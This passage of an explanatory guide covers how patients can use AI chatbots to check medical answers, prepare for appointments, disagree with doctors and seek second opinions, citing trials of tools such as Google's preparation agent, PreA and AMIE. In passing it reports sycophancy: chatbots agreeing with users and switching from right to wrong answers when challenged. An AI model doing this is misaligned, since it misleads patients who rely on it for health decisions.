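3. Ask again in a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory turned off, without revealing the answer he wants: "A 45-year-old man has had low back pain for three weeks, with no leg weakness, numbness, fever or history of cancer. What do guidelines recommend about scans? Tell me if anything in this question is mistaken."
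4. Find a guideline from a medical society or public body, such as the American College of Physicians or England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and read the recommendation itself.
5. Take any remaining doubt to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and not start, stop or change a medicine before then.

Here, the guidelines support the doctor. They advise against routine scans for recent back pain without danger signs, because most of it improves within weeks and scans often show worn discs that have nothing to do with the pain. He would also learn that new leg weakness, numbness around the groin or trouble urinating would be an emergency, and that pain lasting more than six weeks despite treatment might justify a scan. He can now ask, "If this is no better in three weeks, what should we do next?", which the doctor will probably receive better than a demand for an MRI.

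The third step has the best evidence, though it comes from tests of models, not patients. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, the researchers told the models they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first. With both changes, the GPT models rejected the senseless drug requests 94 percent of the time and gave the right reason. The example above uses a simpler version of the same idea by inviting the AI to point out mistakes, which may not work as well with subtler errors.

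Opening the sources a chatbot cites is worthwhile because so many citations are wrong, but no trial has shown how often patients catch the mistakes or whether they make better decisions afterwards. Asking the chatbot for the opposing case is sensible but untested, and a sycophantic chatbot may simply change sides. Aaron Fanous and colleagues reported in 2025 that when users challenged three leading models on mathematical and medical questions, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 percent of cases. So if a chatbot changes its answer, a patient should judge the reasons it gives and ignore the change itself.

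Comparing the answer with a guideline and asking a clinician are also common-sense but untested methods. A guideline helps in an argument because doctors and insurers already accept it as an authority. But it may not cover a patient with several illnesses, which is a good reason to ask a clinician.

How carefully a patient should check an answer depends on what they will do with it. If they only use it to ask their doctor a question, a mistake does little harm because the doctor can correct it. Before sending an appeal letter, they should at least check its sources. Someone thinking of stopping a drug should go straight to the last step, whatever the first four have shown.

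### Teaching people to question the answer

People can learn some of this caution in a few minutes. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomized Australian adults who had no university education and had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and analyzed 592 of them. One group watched a 3-minute-40-second animation about what ChatGPT can and can't do, another looked at seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw an infographic on healthy eating. Community members helped write the material, and one of them proposed the research question.

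Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Lower-risk questions covered general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" Higher-risk questions involved personal advice that normally requires a clinician, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Control |
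|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge about ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation lowered people's intention to ask higher-risk questions by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for such a short lesson, without lowering their intention to ask safer ones. It also worked better than the images, but people had to stay for the full animation and only had to spend a minute on the images, so the extra time may explain the difference.

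Ayre and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the lesson, so the trial can't show what people did when they next had a worrying symptom. The knowledge test also covered the same messages as the lesson. More importantly, participants never had to judge whether an actual answer was right. The lesson taught them which questions to avoid, which is a different skill. The lesson may also be too cautious for current models. One of its higher-risk questions was about interpreting a blood test, the kind of question that helped the woman with the abnormal kidney result in the earlier example.

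In a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, patient advocates Hugo Campos and Liz Salmi say people should learn a more ambitious skill, which they call "critical AI health literacy." They define it as the ability to use AI strategically to examine what affects one's health and who holds power over it, to judge AI's answers for bias, and to act on the result. They consider writing good prompts the bare minimum. The other skills they list are checking accuracy against several sources, understanding the commercial and political interests behind an AI tool, and treating AI as a thinking partner rather than an oracle.

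They also want patients to use AI to resist institutions whose priorities conflict with their own, and Campos gives his own case as an example. His health system's supplier contracts ruled out the brand of implanted defibrillator he had relied on for 18 years, so he used several AI tools to compare devices and draft grievance letters. The commentary says this reshaped the decision, but it doesn't say which device he received.

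A sycophantic chatbot can easily agree with a patient who is already suspicious of a hospital, as the Winters complaint illustrates, so patients need to be at least as skeptical of the chatbot as of the hospital. No trial has tested whether people who learn the full set of skills get better care.

Salmi used the skills well in her own case. She had taken ropinirole for restless legs syndrome since 2019, and by 2024 the drug was making her symptoms worse. On Reddit she learned of updated guidelines that no longer recommended this type of drug as the first choice. She downloaded the guidelines and the studies behind them, had GPT-4o condense them to one page, and sent the page to her doctor before an appointment. The doctor read the summary, reviewed the guidelines, and agreed to taper her off the drug and start her on another. Two months later, she was sleeping better. Like Bowen Wan, she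 wanted to come off a medicine she believed was harming her, but she used AI to persuade her doctor to supervise the change.

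## Preparing for an appointment with AI

Liz Salmi sent her doctor a one-page summary before the appointment, so they could spend the visit deciding what to do. Most patients have to explain the problem and ask for what they want in the same few minutes. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) say in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* that routine primary care visits last 15 to 20 minutes in the US and often 10 minutes or less in the UK and Japan.

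Patients easily leave out their main concern when time is short. In *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang (2026) point out that many begin with whatever is easiest to describe and mention other problems only if the doctor invites them to. They cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patient and physician described the main complaint differently in about a third of cases. They also cite a study of 20 family physicians, whose patients left with fewer concerns unaddressed when the physician asked if there was "something else" they wanted to discuss. Those visits took no longer than the physicians' usual ones.

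Patients can bring their own list of questions to an appointment. As an earlier section described, printed question lists lead patients to ask slightly more questions. A chatbot can write a list for one person's problem and ask about things the person hadn't thought to mention.

### How Google's preparation tool works

Tan and colleagues, who work at Google, built an AI agent that takes patients through five steps:

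1. It gathers context by asking what kind of visit is coming up, what the problem is and what has changed since the last visit. It collects only as much history as the later steps need.
2. It sets expectations by describing what the doctor will probably ask and which tests the doctor may order.
3. It explains medical terms and answers general health questions in plain language.
4. It helps the patient pick the three most important questions. It also encourages questions about alternatives, such as a less invasive test, and about what to do if a treatment fails.
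5. It summarizes the conversation on a "prep sheet", which it updates after every reply.

The researchers instructed the agent not to diagnose or recommend treatment. Patients could copy or save the sheet, and they decided whether to show it to anyone.

The fourth step, asking about alternatives, matters most for the patient's bargaining position. A doctor can brush aside a general worry more easily than a request to compare options and give reasons.

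### Whether people felt better prepared

The researchers tested the agent in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. They compared it with a plain chatbot that ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also kept a prep sheet. The chatbot's instructions were mostly to respond as it normally would, stay on health topics and not give medical advice. The analysis covers 802 American adults, who had 866 conversations.

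Patients answered a survey after 460 of these conversations. Three primary care doctors, who did not know how the study worked, rated 272 completed conversations.

| Share of conversations with a favorable rating | Structured agent | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient felt able to make the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% |
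| Doctors found every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctors found the questions and summary suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Doctors found every step medically safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

All of these differences except the one in safety are statistically significant. Because both chatbots used the same model, the improvement probably came from the instructions, and a patient can give any chatbot similar instructions.

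However, the plain chatbot did well on one task, listing questions to ask the doctor. The doctors considered its lists as complete as the structured agent's (88.5 and 89.0 percent), but less well tailored to the patient. Someone who simply asks a chatbot for such a list will probably get a decent one.

Patients' ratings did not correlate with doctors' ratings of the same conversations, so how ready a patient feels may not reflect how well prepared they are.

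Everyone in the trial used AI, so the trial can't show that AI prepares people better than ten minutes with a pen and paper. The comparison between the two chatbots is also less reliable because fewer than one in seven of the 5,960 people Google randomized had a conversation the researchers could analyze, and the two remaining groups differed somewhat. For example, 35 percent of the structured agent's conversations were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23 percent of the plain chatbot's. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, users of the structured agent still felt better prepared and surer of what to ask, but their advantage in feeling able to make the most of the visit was no longer statistically significant.

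Patients abandoned 42 percent of the conversations, at about the same rate in both groups. The doctors rated only finished conversations, so their ratings may overstate how well both chatbots performed. The trial also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections, so it missed some of the visits in which patients are most likely to keep quiet out of embarrassment.

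The trial collected very little data on the appointments themselves. Two weeks after the conversation, only 59 people who had since seen a clinician answered a follow-up survey. Of the 46 who had used the structured agent, 33 (71.7 percent) said they had raised the topics they prepared, as did 9 of the 13 (69.2 percent) who had used the plain chatbot. One more such answer in the plain chatbot group would have given it the higher rate. The survey did not cover how the doctor responded. Of the five steps from information to result, the trial provides good evidence that people felt more informed, weak evidence that most of them acted on the information, and no evidence on whether any doctor changed a decision.

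### A hospital chatbot in the waiting room

With Google's preparation tool, the patient kept the prep sheet. Hospitals can also run the chatbot conversation themselves and send the results to the doctor, which makes the chatbot institutional AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two hospitals in western China, where many people see a specialist without a referral.

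The chatbot PreA (short for "pre-assessment") ran on a small OpenAI model. In the waiting room, patients or their relatives spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions about symptoms and history by voice or text on a phone. PreA then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it, and analyzed 2,069 of them. Help from staff made no significant difference. These are the results for patients who used PreA alone and those who did not use it:

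| Average | With PreA | Without PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation (minutes) | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Patient's rating of how easy communication was (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient's rating of the doctor's attentiveness (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Doctor's rating of how much the report helped (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultation length is the most reliable of these results, because it came from hospital records and the PreA system. The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and some may have given higher scores because the hospital had offered them something new.

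Doctors could also tell which group each patient was in, because reports for the comparison group contained only age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, writes that doctors will almost always find a structured report more useful than that. The large gap in the doctors' ratings mostly shows that some history is better than none. A trial could measure what the AI adds by giving the comparison group a short paper form with the same questions.

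### Who gains from a shorter visit

PreA cut 76 seconds from the average consultation. The saved time could give more power to either the patient or the clinic, depending on who gets to use it.

The clinic seems to have used most of the time saved to see more patients. Doctors in the trial saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Waiting times were about the same for both groups. Seeing more patients is valuable in a crowded hospital, where some might otherwise have gone without care. But each patient had less time with the doctor, the only person there who could order a scan, and did some of the clinic's work beforehand (a later section discusses who bears that burden).

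Shorter visits may still serve patients well, because a doctor who has already read the history doesn't need to spend the visit collecting it. Three minutes of discussion could be worth more than four and a half minutes spent mostly on routine questions, and patients did report that communication was easier. The trial did not record how doctors and patients used the time, so it can't show whether patients benefited in this way. Basu notes that these consultations were already very short by international standards, and he does not accept that shorter is better without evidence on diagnosis or safety.

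The trial's researchers also checked whether doctors were copying the AI's suggestions. They trained a computer model to tell the doctors' notes on PreA patients from their notes on other patients, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. The researchers found this reassuring, but it is less encouraging for patients who hope that better preparation will get them a different decision, because doctors who read the reports apparently decided much as they would have without them.

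That isn't conclusive, since many of the notes were incomplete and the test could have missed small changes. PreA was also a poor test of advocacy. Its report covered symptoms, history, likely diagnoses, tests and treatments, but the researchers don't mention a place in it for what the patient wanted from the visit. On this evidence, PreA made visits more pleasant for patients and more productive for the clinic, and it gave the clinic more power than it gave patients.

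### When the AI asks the questions

Google tested a more thorough AI interviewer, AMIE, at a primary care practice in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a detailed history, summarized it so the patient could correct it, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic sent the doctor the full transcript and a summary. The study analyzed 98 patients and had no comparison group. It has since appeared in The Lancet, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

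A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues count three chats where the physician corrected or clarified something, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. These are good results, but the clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems and pregnancy.

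When an AI leads the conversation, patients don't need to know which details matter. Having to know this was the main difficulty in the Oxford experiment on chatbots and triage. Ten doctors who saw many of the study's patients said in interviews that they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it checking them, which left more time for advice and decisions. They also found these patients better organized than those who had searched online by themselves.

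Doctors returned 60 surveys about AMIE. In 44 of them, the doctor had read the transcript or summary, and in 57 percent of those, the doctor said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. This is more promising than the PreA result, but it relies on doctors' own impressions, and the survey does not show whether patients wanted the changes. In the other 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read either document, partly because staff had to email them separately from the medical record.

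But patients also give up some control when the clinic's AI asks the questions. A patient who prepares with their own chatbot chooses what to tell the doctor and in what order, while AMIE passes on everything the patient said, including any offhand remark they might have kept to themselves, along with a list of diagnoses that could narrow the doctor's thinking before the appointment. Fewer than half of the patients believed AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy.

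An AI interview can bring out a concern that the booking system missed. Two people had to leave the AMIE study because they turned out to want to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded another reason for the visit. But an AI's summary can distort what a patient says. In an example from Sorin and Klang, a patient tells an AI, "I think this is anxiety," and the summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety." They also cite a study in which GPT-4 left relevant information out of 47 percent of its summaries of doctors' emergency department notes. That study did not involve patient interviews, and nobody has measured how often an AI interview loses the patient's main concern.

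In another of their examples, a patient who has been tired for months asks for a thyroid test. She mentions that she has slept badly since her shifts changed three weeks ago, and the AI wrongly writes in its summary that her tiredness began then. A doctor who read the summary might blame the new shifts and see no need for the test.

A patient whose clinic offers an AI interview should read the summary before it goes to the doctor, correct any wrong dates or guesses stated as facts, and add what they most want from the visit. If they would rather discuss something in person, they can write that they have one more matter to raise, without giving details.

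### A one-page brief

A patient can get many of the same benefits by having their own chatbot interview them and keeping control of the page it writes. Suppose a 58-year-old mail carrier has had aching thighs since July. He suspects atorvastatin, the cholesterol drug he started in May, and he is thinking of quitting it. His appointment is in the clinic's diary as a routine cholesterol check, so the doctor won't expect to hear about his legs. He could begin with a message modeled on Google's five steps:

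> I'm seeing my doctor on Thursday for about 15 minutes. Help me prepare, but don't diagnose me. First ask what is bothering me and whether there is anything else. Then ask, one question at a time, about my symptoms, history, medicines and what I most want from the visit. Tell me what the doctor will probably ask or check. Suggest three questions for me to ask, most important first, including one about alternatives. Then write one page that starts with the decision I want. Keep my own words for my symptoms, label my guesses as guesses, and write "not discussed" where I gave no answer.

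After he has answered the questions and corrected the draft, the page might read:

> I want to decide today whether to pause, reduce or change my atorvastatin, because my legs ache and I am close to giving it up. I'm 58 and deliver mail on foot. I started atorvastatin 40 mg in May for high cholesterol, and I have never had a heart attack or stroke. Both thighs have ached since July, and they are worst at the end of a shift. I can still climb stairs and get out of a chair normally, and my urine has not been dark. I also take losartan 50 mg for blood pressure, and no supplements. I have three questions, most important first: (1) Could the atorvastatin be causing this, and would a blood test help us find out? (2) Could I take a short break from it, then try a lower dose or a different statin? (3) If I can't take any statin, what else would lower my risk, and by how much? I am most worried that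 I could lose my job if I can't walk my route.

The first draft might well have called the problem "statin muscle pain". He should change that, because the statin is only his guess at the cause. In 2022, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled the large statin trials and concluded that the drugs caused fewer than one in ten of the muscle symptoms reported by people taking them. His doctor may know this and be skeptical of a page that names the drug as the cause. The first question leaves room for other causes, such as an underactive thyroid or the walking.

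He should also choose the order of the questions himself. A chatbot can guess which matter most medically, but only he knows that he will probably stop the drug if nothing changes. The line about his job is unlikely to be in his medical record, and it helps the doctor see why "put up with it for now" would be a bad answer. The limit of three comes from Google's instructions to its agent, and no study has compared it with a longer list.

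The decision goes at the top because the doctor may read no further. Specialists in the PreA trial spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. He can send the page through the patient portal a few days ahead, but he should also bring a printed copy, since the doctors in Boston often hadn't seen AMIE's summary. He can then open the visit by saying the first line aloud, "I'd like us to decide today what to do about my atorvastatin." This corrects the reason for the visit in the clinic's diary and raises his main concern while there is still time to discuss it.

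The page doesn't need to include everything the chatbot told him. *How to use AI to prepare for a doctor's visit* (2026), a local news report of advice from the University of Rochester Medical Center's health system, recommends using chatbots to organize questions but tells patients to ask their care team what a test result means for them. He should still be ready to explain what he has read. *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen* (Elwyn, 2026) describes an editorial in which the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz urges doctors to ask, "What have you learned so far, and what do you think it means?" The mail carrier could answer, "I read that statins can cause muscle aches, but that most aches have another cause. I'd like to know which applies to me."

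If time runs short, he should get an answer to the first question and ask how to get the others answered, perhaps by message or at a follow-up visit. Before he leaves, he should ask how long to try the new plan and which symptoms mean he should call sooner. Severe weakness or dark urine can be a sign of serious muscle damage, so if either appears before Thursday's appointment, he should call the same day.

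## Asking, disagreeing and getting a second opinion

The mail carrier can stop taking his statin by himself, but he needs his doctor to prescribe a different one. Researchers can test whether asking works by sending doctors actors who describe the same symptoms but ask for different things.

### What doctors do when patients ask

Richard Kravitz and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, published as *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005). Actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13 percent of visits.

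Some actors described the symptoms of major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, a milder low mood after a stressful event, which often passes without drugs. The actors were randomly assigned to ask for an advertised brand of antidepressant, ask more generally about medicine, or make no request.

| Result | No request | General request | Request for a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
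| Major depression: doctor prescribed an antidepressant | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Major depression: doctor offered minimally acceptable care | 56% | 98% | 90% |
| Adjustment disorder: doctor prescribed an antidepressant | 10% | 39% | 55% |

Care counted as minimally acceptable if it included an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional, or a follow-up within two weeks. Among actors portraying major depression, 44 percent of those who asked for nothing received none of these, compared with 2 percent of those who made a general request.

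Asking also got people drugs they probably did not need. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 39 percent of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who made a general request, and to more than half of those who named a brand. After a general request, doctors prescribed about twice as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder, but after a brand request they prescribed equally often for both, perhaps because the brand name distracted them from the diagnosis.

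deGier (2006), in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression*, describes a further analysis led by Mitchell Feldman of the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors evaluated depression more thoroughly after a general request than after a brand request or none, and were more likely to check for suicidal thoughts. One explanation is that a general question invites the doctor to investigate, while a brand name invites a yes or a no. When the actors with major depression asked for nothing, doctors who did more to explore their concerns also prescribed more often. A request may therefore partly make up for a doctor who asks few questions.

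Requests for other drugs can do more harm. In a 2014 experiment, John McKinlay and colleagues showed 192 primary care doctors videos of actors playing patients. About 20 percent of the doctors said they would prescribe oxycodone, an addictive opioid, to a patient with sciatica who asked for it by name, compared with 1 percent when the patient made no specific request.

These results suggest that chatbot users may do better to ask about the problem before asking for a product. "Could medicine help with this?" lets the doctor consider other options, even if the chatbot has already named a drug. The experiments provide less evidence about requests that a doctor can't grant alone. A doctor can write a prescription in a minute, but a scan or a specialist's appointment may need an insurer's approval or a place on a waiting list. Because the actors weren't ill, the experiments also couldn't measure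 whether asking improved patients' health.

### When a patient shows knowledge

Patients can also use knowledge to avoid treatment. Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, sent pairs of actors with identical flu-like symptoms to the same doctors in China. One actor in each pair asked a question that showed knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, while the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics less often to the actor who asked the question and told that actor more about possible side effects. That actor's drugs also cost less. But asking the question made the interaction with the doctor worse.

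Chinese doctors had strong financial reasons to prescribe. A follow-up experiment, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), tried to separate those incentives from patients' demands. In some visits, the actors indicated they would buy any medicine elsewhere, so the hospital would earn nothing from it. The researchers concluded that antibiotic overuse came mainly from doctors rather than from patients' demands.

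This fits Johnson and Rehavi's account of childbirth, in which obstetricians give more careful advice to patients who they think would notice bad advice. The actors in China were not doctors, though, and needed only one well-chosen question to be treated as informed. A chatbot can easily supply either a question like that or a confident one based on a mistake, and the antidepressant experiment suggests that many doctors would go along with the mistake.

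### Patients who bring AI to the consultation

No published experiment appears to have sent actors to doctors with advice from a chatbot. The evidence comes mostly from patients' own accounts. The most detailed are in *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients in China. The patients, whose conditions ranged from kidney stones to cancer, recorded what they asked LLMs, what clinicians told them and how they handled any conflict. Of 587 diary entries about a consultation, 478 involved only an LLM, 29 only a clinician, and 80 both.

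When the LLM's answer matched the doctor's advice, patients generally felt more confident in the advice and followed it. So using AI to check a doctor's advice can strengthen trust in the doctor as well as weaken it. When the answer and the advice conflicted, patients compared the reasons for each, sometimes asked a second LLM, and occasionally challenged the doctor.

One woman's doctor had recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. According to the LLM, one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue. She decided to have one round and ask for medication if the doctor suggested another, and the doctor later agreed that this was workable. Another woman's doctor wanted to schedule surgery on her uterus that day because otherwise there would be no bed. She held off to consult the LLM and her family, and said afterwards, "the initiative is in my own hands".

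Cao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are shifting power towards patients. They have good evidence that these patients felt and acted more like participants in the decision, but much less that doctors changed their minds, because they did not interview the doctors or compare the patients with others who had no LLM. The diaries also do not show whether delaying the surgery was wise. The patients were an unusual group: 21 of the 25 were women, their average age was 25, and nearly all had degrees. The researchers excluded ten people who wrote too little, so the least engaged users are probably missing.

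The researchers are wary of the patients' new confidence, which they call "fragile agency", because a person can challenge a doctor using an LLM's answer that they have no way to judge. An LLM can also change what a patient reports. One woman with an ear problem learned the typical symptoms of a middle ear infection from an LLM and concluded that she had one. When she told her doctor, he asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound. She said yes, and he examined her again and confirmed the infection. The second examination checked her account, but a doctor who relied on her words alone could have made the wrong diagnosis if the LLM had described the wrong illness.

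AI seems to make some people more willing to speak up. In a West Health and Gallup survey, 46 percent of people who had recently used AI for health said it made them more confident asking a provider questions. The survey can't show whether that confidence changed the answers providers gave.

#### How clinicians react

Doctors' reactions to patients who used the early internet are a rough guide to how they may react to patients who use AI. Elizabeth Murray and colleagues surveyed 1,050 American doctors and reported in 2003 that 85 percent had had a patient bring information from the internet to a visit. The doctors thought accurate, relevant information helped and inaccurate information did harm. But the most consistent predictor of a worse relationship was the doctor's feeling that the patient was challenging their authority. Thirty-eight percent said the information made the visit less efficient,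 particularly when the patient wanted something inappropriate.

Today's doctors may feel differently about chatbots, which many of them use at work, but some of the same irritation seems likely when a patient reads out a long answer that the doctor has no time to check. A patient can reduce it by bringing the evidence behind the answer. If the patient says "The kidney guideline recommends repeating this test" instead of "ChatGPT says I need another test," the doctor has something to look up and less reason to argue about ChatGPT. Liz Salmi took this approach when she sent her doctor a page based on the guidelines for restless legs.

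A patient doesn't have to volunteer that a chatbot helped, but should say so if the doctor asks. Mentioning it also helps when the chatbot suggested a symptom or diagnosis the patient would not have thought of, because the doctor can then ask about it more carefully.

### Five steps for disagreeing

A patient who thinks a clinician is wrong can usually start small and go further only if they have to:

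1. **State the concern.** One or two sentences are enough, with the fact behind the worry and the decision the patient wants. The visit brief from the previous section may already contain them. AI can cut a long complaint down to its main point and find the relevant guideline, which the patient should open before quoting it.
2. **Ask what would change the clinician's mind.** "What would you need to see to order the scan?" turns a refusal into a list of conditions. AI can compare those conditions, or the criteria in a guideline, with the patient's record. It may find one the patient already meets, or show that the clinician is right.
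3. **Ask the clinician to record the request and the reasons for refusing.** Another doctor can then see what happened, and the patient can check the note in the portal. AI can explain the note and draft a short message if something important is missing.
4. **Request a second opinion.** AI can suggest the right kind of specialist, list the documents to send and write a neutral summary of the question.
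5. **Use the formal route.** In the US, this often starts with the hospital's patient advocate or grievance office, followed by the state health department. In England, a hospital's Patient Advice and Liaison Service can help informally, and a patient who is unhappy with the reply to a formal complaint can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. AI can find the correct office and deadline and turn messages and notes into a dated timeline.

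The first step closely resembles what the actors did, so it has some experimental support. The others rest mainly on common sense. Asking for a written record is the easiest step to get wrong, because it can sound like preparation for a lawsuit. "Could you put your reasons in my notes, so I can remember them?" is less likely to make a doctor defensive. Formal complaints are usually too slow to change a treatment decision due this week. They suit repeated refusals, rude treatment or a mistake that has already caused harm better.

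In an invented case, a 62-year-old retired teacher has anemia caused by low iron, and his doctor wants to treat it with tablets. A chatbot has told him that slow bleeding in the gut is a common cause in men his age, and that the bleeding sometimes comes from cancer. He checks this against the American Gastroenterological Association's guideline, which recommends using a camera to examine both the upper gut and the bowel in men with this kind of anemia.

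"I'm worried I could be losing blood from my gut," he says. "The guideline recommends a camera test for men with iron deficiency anemia. Is there a reason it doesn't apply to me?" The doctor replies, "You gave up meat last year, and that's the most likely explanation. Let's try iron for three months." He asks, "What would you need to see to refer me now?" She says, "Weight loss, blood in your stool, or a close relative with bowel cancer." "My father had it at 58," he says. The doctor finds no mention of this in his record and agrees to refer him.

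His second question is the useful one, because it brings out a fact neither of them had thought to mention. If the doctor had still refused, the patient could have said, "I understand. Could you note why you'd rather wait? I'd also like to hear what a gastroenterologist thinks." He would have had a strong case even without his father's illness, because the guideline does not require a family history.

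The chatbot could have prepared him better by asking beforehand whether any of his relatives had had cancer. It could also have encouraged him too much, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. A patient who describes a doctor as dismissive may well get a sympathetic reply and a more strongly worded letter. Before going beyond the second step, the patient should ask the chatbot to argue the doctor's side, and drop the matter if the argument is convincing.

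### What a second opinion can change

Second opinions from doctors often differ from the first. In 2015, Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and Mark Graber studied 6,791 cases from an American program that patients could contact themselves for a second opinion. The second opinion changed the diagnosis in about 15 percent of cases and the treatment in about 37 percent. In 2017, Monica Van Such and colleagues reported on 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, often because the diagnosis was uncertain. The final diagnosis was distinctly different from the original in 21 percent of cases, the same in 12 percent, and a refinement of the original in the rest.

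People seek second opinions, and doctors refer patients, when a case is difficult or the first answer seems unsatisfactory, so these figures do not show that a typical patient has a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis. Neither study followed patients for long enough to show that the second opinion improved their health. Still, for a patient in serious doubt, the chance of a different plan is high enough to make asking worthwhile, especially before major surgery or cancer treatment.

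Access to a second opinion depends on the country and the insurer. Patients in England have no legal right to one, although the NHS says clinicians rarely refuse to arrange it. In the US, Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, covers a second opinion before non-emergency surgery, and a third if the first two differ. Private insurers set their own rules, and patients should check whether the second doctor is in the network before booking.

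A chatbot can give an opinion in seconds, but it can't examine the patient, order a test or write a referral. Its opinion is most useful for deciding whether to see another doctor and what to ask. The patient should give it the symptoms and results first and the doctor's conclusion only afterwards, so that the conclusion doesn't influence the answer. For the same reason, the second doctor should receive the original scans or biopsy slides as well as the first doctor's report on them. A second opinion that agrees with the first is also useful, because the patient can stop spending time and money on the dispute.

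### Martha's Rule

Second opinions usually take days or weeks, but a patient getting worse on a hospital ward may have only hours. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, after her family had repeatedly raised concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if her doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for a rule that would let families call in a different team.

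Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff in English hospitals can phone a dedicated number to ask for an urgent review when someone is deteriorating and they feel nobody is listening. This gives patients bargaining power that information alone does not. Relatives don't have to rely on the ward doctor's willingness to reconsider, because clinicians outside the team respond to the call. Ward staff can't refuse the review, though the reviewers may still agree with the original plan.

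NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the latest full breakdown of the calls:

| Calls from September 2024 to March 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 13,481 | 100% |
| Calls related to acute deterioration | 4,336 | 32% of all calls |
| Transfers to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care | 574 | 13% of deterioration calls |
| Other changes in treatment | 1,930 | 45% of deterioration calls |

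Seventy-two percent of the calls came through the process for families and carers. Together, the transfers and other changes account for 2,504 calls, or about 19 percent of the total. Use has grown since then. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July, including a monthly record of 1,678 in July.

Unlike most evidence on patients speaking up, these figures record what the other party did next. They don't show how many lives the rule has saved, because some of the patients would have received the same treatment a little later without a call, and there is no comparison group to show how many. A three-year national research program that began in July 2026 is studying how hospitals apply the rule.

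The other calls may also have helped. According to BMJ Group's *Martha's rule*, NHS England said that by December 2025 more than 6,000 calls about clinical care, communication or coordination had led to "meaningful improvements" in care or in navigating the system. That result is vaguer than a transfer to intensive care, and NHS England runs the scheme.

Staff use the rule as well. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) counts 1,781 staff calls by February 2026, of which 61 percent helped identify acute deterioration. The rate for everyone else works out at a little over a quarter. Professionals are better at recognizing a patient in danger. But a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary review, so it makes sense for families to call even if most of their calls don't identify a deterioration.

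In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital that has run a service of this kind for six years, first as Call for Concern and now as part of the national program. For many years it received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people who were truly worried about a patient. Greater awareness has since brought more calls about complaints and waiting times, which the service was not designed to handle. The nurse wants hospitals to provide other routes for these concerns and to support staff who take difficult calls.

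The government extended the rule to all maternity settings in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. A pilot at seven NHS trusts took 69 calls in about six months. Some patients went on to have urgent surgery or intensive care, and the hospitals needed no extra clinical staff.

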